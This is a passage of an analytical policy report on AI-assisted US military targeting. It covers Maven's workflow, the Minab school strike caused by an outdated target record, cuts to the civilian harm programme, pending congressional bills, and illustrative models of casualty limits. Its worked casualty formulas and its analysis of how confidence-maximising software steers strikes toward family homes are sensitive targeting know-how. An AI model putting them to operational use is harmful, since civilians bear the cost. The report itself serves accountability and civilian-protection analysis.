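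2. An operator picks a possible target and moves it into a "workflow", where commanders can consider it.
3. Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack and proposes a direction of attack and a weapon.
4. An officer reviews the target and approves or rejects the strike.
5. After the strike, Maven reviews the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

Stanley said staff used to move detections by hand between "eight or nine systems" to do this work. Combining the systems mostly saves clerical effort. But each transfer may also have given someone a reason to look at the target again, and a faster process needs deliberate checks to replace those second looks. It is not publicly known where the casualty estimate and the no-strike list fit into the workflow.

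Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven in late 2024. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

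### A thousand targets a day

Retired general Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said his staff had built a system that could attack more than a thousand targets a day. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US forces reached that rate on the first day of the war. But they averaged about 340 a day over the first 38 days, based on the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck. Israel had averaged 429 a day in the first five weeks in Gaza, a far smaller territory.

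Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article for the website Foreign Policy In Focus, that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. He links the figure to a Reuters story from March 20, which is probably too early for such a high total, but the figure is close to the White House's later count of targets. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed a target, suggested a weapon or just displayed the site on a map. The figure shows how much the campaign depended on Maven, but not how many targets Maven found.

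In March, while it was still investigating the Minab school strike, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding and spread its use across the military. The US Army will manage future contracts, according to the technology site Dataconomy, and more than 20,000 people already use the system. The original contract, from May 2024, was worth $480 million, and within a year the Pentagon had raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion.

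### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) concluded from satellite images, social media posts and verified videos that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the base. One video shows a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, hitting the base. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds.

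The number of dead is uncertain. Iranian state media reported 182 people killed, 168 of them children, while Bloomberg counted at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives 168 as the minimum total death toll, so some of the confusion may come from reporters using the same number in two ways. Even a total of 150 would exceed the 141 deaths that US military investigators considered possible in the al-Jadidah strike in Mosul.

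### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the earliest satellite images, and a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covers several later changes. The 2018 image in the table comes from Erfan's summary. The entries on US records come from press reports that 25 senators cited in a July 13 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026).

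| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | |
| By 2016 | A barrier separates them, and the school has its own entrances | |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | |
| 2018 | Painted walls and a football pitch are visible | |
| 2019 | | An analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school |
| After 2019 | | Staff review the site several times but don't update the target database |
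| February 28, 2026 | A missile hits the school | The database still lists a military site |

The analyst had entered the note in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter that the military kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst's warning.

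The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the planners' imagery was seven years old. That would be very old for a strike planned in advance, since the 2015 US instruction on casualty estimates allowed images no more than 180 days old, even with a commander's extension. But old imagery can't be the whole explanation, because pictures from 2019 would already have shown the separate entrances and the play area, and an analyst recognised the school that same year. The military label was probably older than the pictures, and later reviewers seem to have accepted it without looking closely.

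Anonymous sources told CNN that the target database contained alerts warning that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they hurried to supply targets for the start of the war. The Pentagon has not confirmed the sources' account.

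US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

It is not publicly known whether the school was on the no-strike list. Military experts told Albergotti that anyone who identified the target as a school would have removed it from the target list. It is therefore likely that the school was missing from the no-strike list or that nobody matched its entry to the target. The same outdated record could have defeated both safeguards, because staff who believe a building is a naval facility have no reason to register it as a school.

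### What the inquiries have found

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen's sources said. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. He submitted his findings to the command in April.

The military had not released its findings by the summer. Cohen's sources said that Central Command "locked down" the investigation and that only a handful of officers could see what witnesses had said. If so, commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran couldn't use the findings to avoid a similar mistake. The sources also said that nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation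 was meant to replace this stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

The senators asked for the full report and a public version by July 20. The Pentagon told Reuters (2026) that the investigation was "ongoing". In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

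The public evidence for US responsibility is strong. The explanation for the mistake depends mostly on leaks, though several news organisations have reported that outdated data was involved. President Donald Trump, who initially suggested that Iran had hit the school, later said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a US mistake was to blame. He also doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

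### What part AI played

AI probably didn't select the school. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources said a fixed site such as the base would have come from a list the US military had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The heise online article *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role.

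Klare writes, however, that the site ended up on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision, and seems to attribute this to Central Command's preliminary assessment. Both accounts could be true if people had listed the target years earlier and software later ranked it or scheduled the strike. If Maven supported almost all the strikes, it was probably used for this one at some stage, but nobody has confirmed that publicly.

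Bloomberg's September investigation attributed more of the failure to AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts before the war. Maven let staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstates this, because the officials named several causes and the Pentagon has not published a finding.

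Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that people have missed. The addition suggests that the check some staff were counting on did not yet exist in February, though it doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned then.

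Bloomberg's account seems to conflict with CNN's, in which alerts existed and commanders bypassed them. The alerts may have stayed in the target database while other staff worked in Maven and never saw them. In that case, the staff mistakenly took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, which is a less familiar form of automation bias than trusting what the software displays.

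Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That is plausible, since the school had a public website and appeared in Iranian business listings, and software can compare old and new satellite images. Some targeting experts want targets to be checked automatically against services such as Google Maps. But a US analyst had already identified the site correctly in 2019, so better detection would have helped only if the result had reached the target database and someone had acted on it.

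### A failure that a casualty limit could not catch

If the planners mistook the school for a naval building, their casualty estimate may have counted no children. The formula from the 2015 US instruction shows how large the error could be. As an invented example, suppose the school had 20,000 square feet of floor space, all within the weapon's hazard area, and the population table gave 10 people per 1,000 square feet for a school during the day.

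- entered as a school: 20 × 10 × 1.0 = 200 casualties
- entered as a purely military building: 0 casualties, because the planners would assume that everyone inside was a lawful target

An estimate of zero civilian casualties would have met any limit, but an estimate of 200 would have exceeded every reported US cut-off, including the 30 set for Osama bin Laden. The actual estimate is not public, and planners may have counted civilians elsewhere, such as in a medical clinic that was also next to the base.

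The missile could also have been aimed at another part of the base and missed, but this is less likely because the reported findings concern the school's own place on the target list. A different aim point would not have changed the estimate much. If the school was inside the hazard area around a nearby target, planners should have counted the children, but they could have done so only if they knew the building was a school.

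So the United States misidentified the target, and it may also have breached its duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows the United States did not take all feasible precautions. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) groups Minab with earlier US mistakes in Afghanistan: a 2015 strike on a medical facility and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

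The strongest defence of the commanders is that they were entitled to rely on a database that trained analysts had reviewed several times. Nobody can personally verify a thousand targets, and an honest mistake is not necessarily a breach of the law. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any output from an AI system.

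For Minab, the answer is probably no if the reports of bypassed alerts are accurate. In al-Jadidah, snipers were firing at Iraqi troops when the general approved the strike. The Minab target was a fixed building, and the senators said the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Getting a new satellite image would have taken little effort. Waiting a day for it might have lost the element of surprise, but the building would still have been there. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

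Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Such use can make a school a military objective, but the reported findings don't include any such use of the school in Minab. The allegation also fits poorly with the explanation about old data, which implies that the planners didn't know they were attacking a school.

The alerts in the database were advisory, so commanders could weigh them against the need for speed. A binding rule might have worked, with software that blocks any target from the strike workflow if nobody has verified it in the past 90 days. Such a rule might have blocked hundreds of legitimate targets on the first day of the war, so commanders would presumably resist it. They could reduce that number by verifying the most important sites first and exempting enemy forces that are about to attack.

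### Can people keep up?

On September 16, 2026, Congress heard testimony on whether AI-assisted targeting moves too fast for people to verify targets. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

"We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth had told the Senate Armed Services Committee earlier in the year. "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official added that an AI tool's operator and the chain of command are responsible for using it lawfully. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define what is appropriate.

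This answers a different question from the one the witnesses raised. By most accounts of Minab, people listed the target, revalidated it and approved the strike. The Pentagon could therefore truthfully say that humans had decided, but their involvement did not prevent the attack on a school.

Suppose an analyst needs two hours to verify a target. Working ten hours a day, 60 analysts can verify 300 targets a day. If commanders want to strike 1,000 on the first day, they need to start the checks several days earlier or attack 700 targets that nobody has recently examined. Software that speeds up the choice of weapons and aircraft makes it easier to carry out 1,000 strikes, but it doesn't help analysts verify targets any faster.

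The military had years to correct the record for Minab. According to The New Arab, time ran short when commanders wanted to use many old records at once and analysts could not update them all before the attack. Faster target generation would add to such a backlog, but a backlog can form without it. Even if only one in every thousand targets had a record as badly out of date as the school's, the 13,000 targets struck by early April would have included 13 such sites.

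The Pentagon could test the witnesses' concern with its own records. For a random sample of targets, it would need to find out when someone last verified each site, whether an alert was active, and how long the approving officer spent on the decision, and then compare this with what the missiles hit.

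## The US civilian harm programme, its reduction and the 2026 bills

In August 2022, four years after the Pentagon removed the casualty cut-off value from its doctrine, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It listed 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. None of the objectives set a limit on expected deaths. The plan relied on specialists to improve the information used for each strike, and on better records of the harm strikes caused.

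The work had begun under the first Trump administration. Finkelstein and Kittrie (2025), in *Evolving the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, trace it to 2017, when Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a study of civilian casualties in the campaign against Islamic State. The reviewers found that the toll was higher than the military had recognised, and that commanders lacked the resources and procedures to strike as accurately as they wanted.

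### Specialists in place of a number

By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of 166 new positions, according to a review from the Stimson Center (2024). Some of the specialists worked at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, where they mapped the locations of civilians and advised commanders on the risks of an operation. The plan also provided for "red teams", which look for signs that planners have misidentified a target. A cut-off value can't prevent misidentification, which was the main cause of civilian casualty incidents in McNeal's figures.

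But specialists can only advise, and a commander can overrule a red team's doubts. When an estimate exceeds a cut-off, by contrast, the local commander can no longer make the decision. The plan therefore offered better information but lacked the "forcing mechanism" that Sarah Holewinski saw in the cut-off.

A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, supported the specialists. It trained 212 people in the year to September 2025 and advised Central Command on how far to trust local organisations' reports of civilian deaths in Yemen, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

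Assessment teams at the commands were to judge whether each strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. A shared database would store their findings, and the lessons would go into training and doctrine. The Joint Staff revised eight doctrine publications in 2024, including the one on targeting.

### No standard for certainty

The most detailed account of the programme is a report of May 13, 2026 by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026). The watchdog found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the programme's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, though an appendix to the report puts the numbers at six and five. The label "mostly complete" was generous because the evaluators counted work that was on track as well as work that was finished.

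One unfinished action is directly relevant to automated targeting. The plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff added standard terms to its doctrine, but doctrine is only advisory. The Joint Staff also never set the level of confidence that an approving officer needs for positive identification. One command could therefore require "high" confidence while another attacked on "moderate", without either breaking a common rule. The Joint Staff disputed this finding, but the Inspector General replied that it had offered no new evidence.

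Other problems predated the cuts. Fourteen parts of the Pentagon struggled to hire and train qualified people. The committee in charge did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and the shared database proved unusable in user tests. Congress's auditors had found in March 2024 that some officials did not know what would count as improvement. The auditors recommended setting performance measures, but the Pentagon refused. Without them, nobody could show how many lives the programme saved, an objection that also applies to the cut-off value.

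### The cuts

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed closing the Center or shrinking it severely. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the instruction that made it standing policy. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision on these proposals by April 2026, but the armed forces had already acted as if he had made one. One command told the Inspector General that it had cut most of its specialists and their work by March 2025. Another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

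In an April 19 letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026), a group of senators cited figures from press reports for the losses at the commands.

| | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists at combatant commands | Not given | Cut by more than 90 per cent | Senator Luján's office |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 | Senator Luján's office |
| Staff of the Center | About 40 | 9 | Department of War |
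| Meetings of the steering committee | 7 in two years | None from January to September 2025 | DoD Inspector General |
| Shared database | First use due October 2025 | Army ended funding | DoD Inspector General |

The senators added that Central Command had reportedly restaffed its team to help with the war in Iran. They also wrote that the Pentagon had eliminated the civilian harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and removed specialists from the teams that develop targets. According to the Pentagon's annual report, the Center lost about two thirds of its staff, but a fall from 40 to 9 is a loss of more than three quarters.

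The written policy stayed in force. In January 2026 it still required commands to assess harm and learn from it, as it had a year earlier, but far fewer people were left to do the work. The loss of staff eroded the programme while leaving less of a trace in the rules than raising a casualty limit does.

### Is the Pentagon breaking the law?

Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the Center and to have a policy on civilian casualties that meets certain criteria. The Inspector General concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy and that the Center lacked tools it needed to carry out its legal duties. He recommended a plan to fix these problems.

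Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for one, replying that the department had complied by naming a senior official for civilian casualties and that the Center still had full-time staff. The Inspector General answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance and assigns the Center specific tasks. The Inspector General's reading is more convincing, because on Colby's argument almost any office with a few employees would satisfy the law.

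Colby promised a review of the Center by the end of January 2026 and a review of the policy by the end of the year. In a July letter published by Representative Crow's office (2026), members of Congress complained that the review of the Center was months overdue. They also asked what had happened to $11.6 million that Congress had meant for the programme in 2026.

The former head of harm assessments at the Center called the Inspector General's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). On the day the report came out, the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept noted that the cancelled database could have helped check such reports. The database as planned could have done so, but the version that users tested would have been little help.

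*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites defence officials who said that the Center still had nine people in July, but that the Pentagon prevented them from investigating major incidents such as the Minab school strike. It is unclear whether a full programme would have prevented that strike, because reviewers had missed the outdated record even while the programme was growing, and the Inspector General found that the programme's work on the civilian environment had not yet reached the commands' intelligence products.

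Raw Story's *Hegseth's swagger meets a reckoning as Pentagon moves to unwind 'pugnacious' purge* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon was moving to restore up to half of the roles Hegseth had cut. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, also said a partial restoration was possible. It is unclear how many roles have been restored.

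### The case for cutting it

The Pentagon's annual report attributes the cuts to changed spending priorities. Finkelstein and Kittrie link them to an order to cut 8 per cent from programmes outside 17 protected areas. Hegseth had suggested he was looking for non-lethal programmes that weakened readiness for war. Critics also feared that the guidance would restrain troops more than the law does. Finkelstein and Kittrie think this could happen if commanders misunderstand the guidance. They wanted to keep the programme but refocus it on accurate targeting and on enemies who use human shields.

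Hegseth's public remarks suggest that he objected to restraint as well as cost. In the first week of the Iran war he promised "no stupid rules of engagement". But Colby had told senators that reducing civilian harm was in the national interest and morally right, and the Department of War (2026) repeated in an August casualty report that protecting civilians is consistent with using force effectively. Many commanders agreed, and the senators' letter refers to a June 2025 memo in which Michael Kurilla, then head of Central Command, opposed the cuts.

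A more substantial objection comes from David Deptula, the retired general who criticised the zero limit in the war against Islamic State. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he welcomed software for finding civilians near a target but argued that a system built for counter-insurgency would not suit a war with China. In such a war, he said, US forces might have to attack thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and the most valuable would be commanders in deep bunkers with no civilians around them.

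Deptula is right about the scale. US forces reportedly attacked 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. In a ten-hour day, Central Command's original ten specialists would have had six minutes per target, and a single specialist would have had 36 seconds.

But many targets in a large war are bases, bridges and headquarters that stay in place for decades, so specialists can check them before the war starts. He also describes isolated bunkers, which leaves out targets like the naval base in Minab, which had a school next to it. A defence official told the magazine that fast operations increase the danger to civilians, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course.

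The Center had started to adapt its methods. It held a war game with the command responsible for the Pacific, and a study it commissioned concluded that commanders in a large war may need to assess harm across a whole area rather than strike by strike. Area-wide assessments would tell them less about individual mistakes but would be more realistic than investigating 1,000 strikes a day.

### AI that looks for civilians

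Software could do some of the checking that a small staff can't. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on several thousand real incidents to work out where AI might help. They wrote for CNA, the research organisation where Lewis had also studied casualty estimates. They suggested starting with tools that would:

- alert the crew when more people appear near the target, because a crew concentrating on the target can miss them
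- compare new images with those behind the casualty estimate, and report changes such as extra cars outside a house
- warn that the vehicle a drone is following is not the one it followed earlier
- recognise protective symbols such as a red cross

The image comparison would do most to make a casualty limit meaningful. Suppose planners estimate two casualties at a house, within a limit of five, and three more cars arrive before the strike. An alert would prompt them to count again, and a new estimate of eight would exceed the limit. But the comparison would not catch a mistake in the original estimate. The play area at the Minab school was visible years before the war, so two recent images would have looked much the same. The comparison also could not detect families sheltering indoors, as in al-Jadidah.

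An alert about approaching people would address a common failure in the cases Khan examined. But many of those civilians arrived after launch, when an alert helps only if the crew can still steer the weapon away.

Lewis and Ilachinski knew of no military that was acquiring technology mainly to protect civilians, although Australia had tested the recognition of protective symbols in the field. There has been some progress since:

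- **Palantir's collateral check.** In a 2025 demonstration, Palantir showed software that searches the no-strike list and other data for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of a target. It can also flag people passing through, and an operator confirms or rejects each detection.
- **A civilian layer in Maven.** The Center developed a map layer that shows targeting staff information about the civilian environment.
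- **An AI assistant.** The Center also built a prototype that analyses such information. In an Army exercise, it cut the time that staff needed to validate the information by 97 per cent, which would reduce an hour's work to less than two minutes.

The 97 per cent figure measures speed, and the Pentagon's annual report doesn't show how often the validated information was right. Palantir's check depends on the search distance, the data and the number of checks, all of which the customer chooses. If staff reduced the search distance from 200 metres to 100, they would get fewer warnings without changing any casualty limit.

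All of this evidence comes from experiments, exercises and demonstrations, and whether any of these tools has stopped a strike is not publicly known. The tools also need current data about civilians. An article in Just Security warned that such data are fragmented and underfunded, and that unless this changes, military AI will reinforce existing blind spots. The Pentagon was developing the assistant the same year it stopped work on the database.

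### What Congress has proposed

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, governs autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets, but barely covers software that recommends targets to people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the annual defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to extend its rules to AI that supports or influences decisions to use force, including in planning, target development and the choice of weapons.

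Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that people on planning teams have different expertise and check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that officials would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

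Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and the Senate's defence bill includes elements of most of them. The table draws on Just Security's comparison of the proposals, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would require | Would it reach casualty estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| House defence bill, section 1524 | Revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that influences decisions to use force, with testing, audit trails and human intervention | Probably, if the estimating software counts as AI |
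| House defence bill, section 1502 | Report AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Only after a failure |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Keep "ultimate human responsibility" over force, test systems in realistic conditions, train operators to override them and record failures | Partly, since reviews must consider risk to "nontargets" |
| Senate defence bill, section 1653 | Keep an accountable human chain of command | No |
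| Coons and Reed | Test systems and classify them by the human judgement they need | No |
| Schiff | Name an accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks, and test systems with civilians realistically present | Indirectly, through the tests |
| Slotkin | Ban AI from nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and lethal force without human judgement | No |
| Gillibrand | Send uncertain outputs to a person for further review and keep audit records | Possibly, if an estimate is one of the outputs |
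| Kelly | Train operators, keep records of targeting decisions and make a civilian harm office permanent | Indirectly, through the office |
| Kelly and Cotton | Study how AI affects the skills of military personnel | No |

The Senate defence bill contains the same three bans as Slotkin's bill but allows no waiver. Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive the ban on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made errors no more often than trained people. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, so a weapon relying on that version would probably have failed the condition. A system that matched people's error rate would meet it, but if that system attacked ten times as many targets, it would make ten times as many mistakes.

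Most of the proposals focus on human approval, which would not have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved it. None of the Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before using it, or to investigate when it has contributed to harm. None of the proposals limits the pace of strikes or sets a casualty limit.

Section 1524 comes closest to covering the casualty estimate, since planners prepare it while choosing a weapon. But the Pentagon could argue that a program that applies the US casualty formula only multiplies numbers and is not AI. The new rules would then cover the software that finds a building but not the calculation of how many people are inside.

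The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). That month Senator Mark Kelly added his provision on "ultimate human responsibility" to the defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Negotiators from both chambers have to agree on a single text, which Congress usually passes in December or January. None of the proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

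## Does optimising for detection confidence lead to breaches of casualty limits?

Software that recommends the strikes with the most certain identification could reduce misidentification, which causes a large share of civilian deaths. But it could also favour strikes on a man when his family is with him, because that may be when officers can be surest of finding him.

An attacker can breach a casualty limit on paper, by approving a strike whose estimated civilian deaths exceed the limit, or in fact, when a strike estimated to be within the limit kills more civilians than it allows. Software can prevent breaches on paper by rejecting every strike whose estimate is too high. It is less clear whether optimising for detection confidence leads to breaches in fact, or to more deaths within the limit.

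### A model of one strike

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An air force attacks one man. Let *q* be the chance that he is the intended lawful target, and *c* the number of bystanders the strike kills. If the identification is wrong, the man is a civilian too, so the strike kills *c* + (1 − *q*) civilians on average. It kills a lawful target with probability *q*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives:

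expected civilian deaths per correct target = (*c* + 1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

The casualty limit applies only to *c*.

The law of war contains no such ratio, but Schmitt and Schauss use similar reasoning in their formula for proportionality. They multiply the value of the military effect by the chance of achieving it, which includes the chance that the identification is right. Dividing by *q* makes the same adjustment. They deal with the wrongly identified person in a separate formula, whereas the model counts him among the bystanders. Because the model treats every lawful target as equally valuable, it can be used to compare ways of attacking the same man, but not to judge whether the expected deaths would be excessive.

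### Choosing the moment

Suppose officers can attack a targeted man on a street or wait until he goes home, where his phone's location, his address and his daily routine all match.

| | On the street | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of correct identification (*q*) | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Bystanders killed (*c*) | 1 | 12 |
| Civilian deaths per correct target | 1.9 | 12.7 |
| With a limit of 15 | Allowed | Allowed |
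| With a limit of 5 | Allowed | Blocked |

A program that maximises *q* selects the home if the limit is 15 and the street if the limit is 5. It breaches neither limit, but it gives bystanders no weight below the limit, so raising the limit from 5 to 15 increases civilian deaths per correct target almost sevenfold. A program that minimised deaths per correct target would choose the street under both limits.

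Optimising for detection confidence can raise the civilian toll only if confidence is higher where there are more bystanders and the casualty limit is loose enough to allow a strike there. Israeli targeting in Gaza seems to have met both conditions, since software matched phones to home addresses and the limit for a junior fighter was 20 civilians. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argues that a program that pools reports of a person's whereabouts will point to the place that keeps recurring, which in Gaza would probably be the family home. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that it was much easier to bomb a family's home, and that "the system is built to look for them in these situations."

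Officers can be surer of where a man is when he is at home, but not of whether he is a fighter. If Lavender's list was 90 per cent right, as its users reported, phone tracking could not raise *q* above 0.90. The strike on the home would then kill 13.4 civilians per correct target.

A target may also move after officers confirm his location. In mid-November 2023, according to Kingsley, the Israeli air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

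With other sensors, optimising for confidence may lead to strikes at moments safer for civilians. A camera can pick out a rocket launcher more easily in an empty field than in a crowded courtyard. With *q* at 0.98 and nobody nearby, the expected toll is 0.02 civilian deaths per correct target. Software that ranks drone images by confidence may therefore direct more strikes to open ground, unlike software that matches phones to addresses, which directs them towards families. No one has publicly measured either tendency.

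Requiring a minimum confidence score can cause the same problem as maximising the score. Suppose that, to prevent misidentification, commanders require *q* to be at least 0.90. This rules out the street, so with a casualty limit of 15 the home is the only option. With a limit of 5, neither strike is allowed, and officers have to gather more evidence or let the man go. If another day of watching raised *q* on the street to 0.90, a strike there would cause 1.2 civilian deaths per correct target. In this example, a strict identification standard protects civilians only if the casualty limit is also strict.

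Commanders also could not safely drop the identification standard and minimise deaths per correct target instead. By that measure, the street would remain the better choice until *q* fell to about 0.15. A program that used only that measure would recommend attacking people who were almost certainly civilians if almost nobody else was nearby. The identification standard therefore has to remain a separate requirement.

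### Mistakes outside the casualty estimate

Now suppose that every strike kills five bystanders, exactly as planners estimated, but identification gets worse. To kill 90 lawful targets, the air force needs:

| Chance of correct identification | Strikes needed | Bystanders killed | Misidentified civilians killed | Civilian deaths per correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 5.7 |
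| 0.60 | 150 | 750 | 60 | 9.0 |

The estimate in every strike file is still five, so the limit blocks no more strikes than before. Most of the 300 additional people killed are bystanders in strikes that the air force would not have needed with better identification.

The danger is greater when the target is a building, because one mistake can mean that everyone presumed to be a fighter is a civilian. If planners believe that a barracks holds 150 soldiers and there is a 1 per cent chance that it is a school, their estimate leaves out 1.5 expected civilian deaths. In a single strike, the result would be either no civilian deaths or 150. In Minab, where the planners apparently had the wrong label for a school, the reported toll was more than 150.

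Optimising for confidence should reduce this error, as long as the score matches the real chance of being right. Whether it does is hard to check for a system such as Lavender. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning", which trains a program on examples of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has confirmed, with no confirmed civilians.

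A program trained in this way can learn how likely a person is to be on the list of known militants, which isn't the same as how likely he is to be a militant. In the simplest version of the method, the two are related as follows:

chance of being a militant = chance of being on the known list ÷ share of all militants on that list

If the program gives a man a 40 per cent chance of being on the list, and the list covers half of all militants, he has an 80 per cent chance of being one. If the list covers 80 per cent of them, the chance falls to 50 per cent. Intelligence staff can therefore get very different confidence levels from the same data by changing their guess about how many militants remain unknown. The formula also assumes that the known militants are typical of the rest, which is doubtful if intelligence services find commanders more easily than recruits. It is not publicly known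 how the Israeli military dealt with this problem.

Data on past incidents suggest that errors that the estimate does not account for are common. Lewis and Ilachinski report that misidentification caused about half of the incidents their organisation analysed in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Even when troops attacked the right target, planners had usually not anticipated the harm to bystanders.

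These findings don't show that casualty limits are useless, because a limit that works prevents strikes with high expected civilian casualties, and the incidents that still occur will mostly be ones nobody foresaw.

### Selecting the underestimates

A limit can also fail when the casualty estimates are right on average. In the earlier example, 100 planned strikes would each kill or injure 10 civilians, and the limit was 8. Only the 50 strikes that analysts had underestimated at 6 were approved, so every approved strike breached the limit.

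The limit still prevented 500 casualties by blocking the other 50 strikes, but it could not screen out the more dangerous strikes because all of them were equally dangerous.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how, when people choose the option with the best estimate, it tends to turn out worse than expected, because an error in its favour often helped it look best. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) extends the argument to any uncertain option accepted because its estimate passes a threshold. A casualty limit works more like this second case, except that the accepted strikes have underestimated tolls rather than overestimated value.

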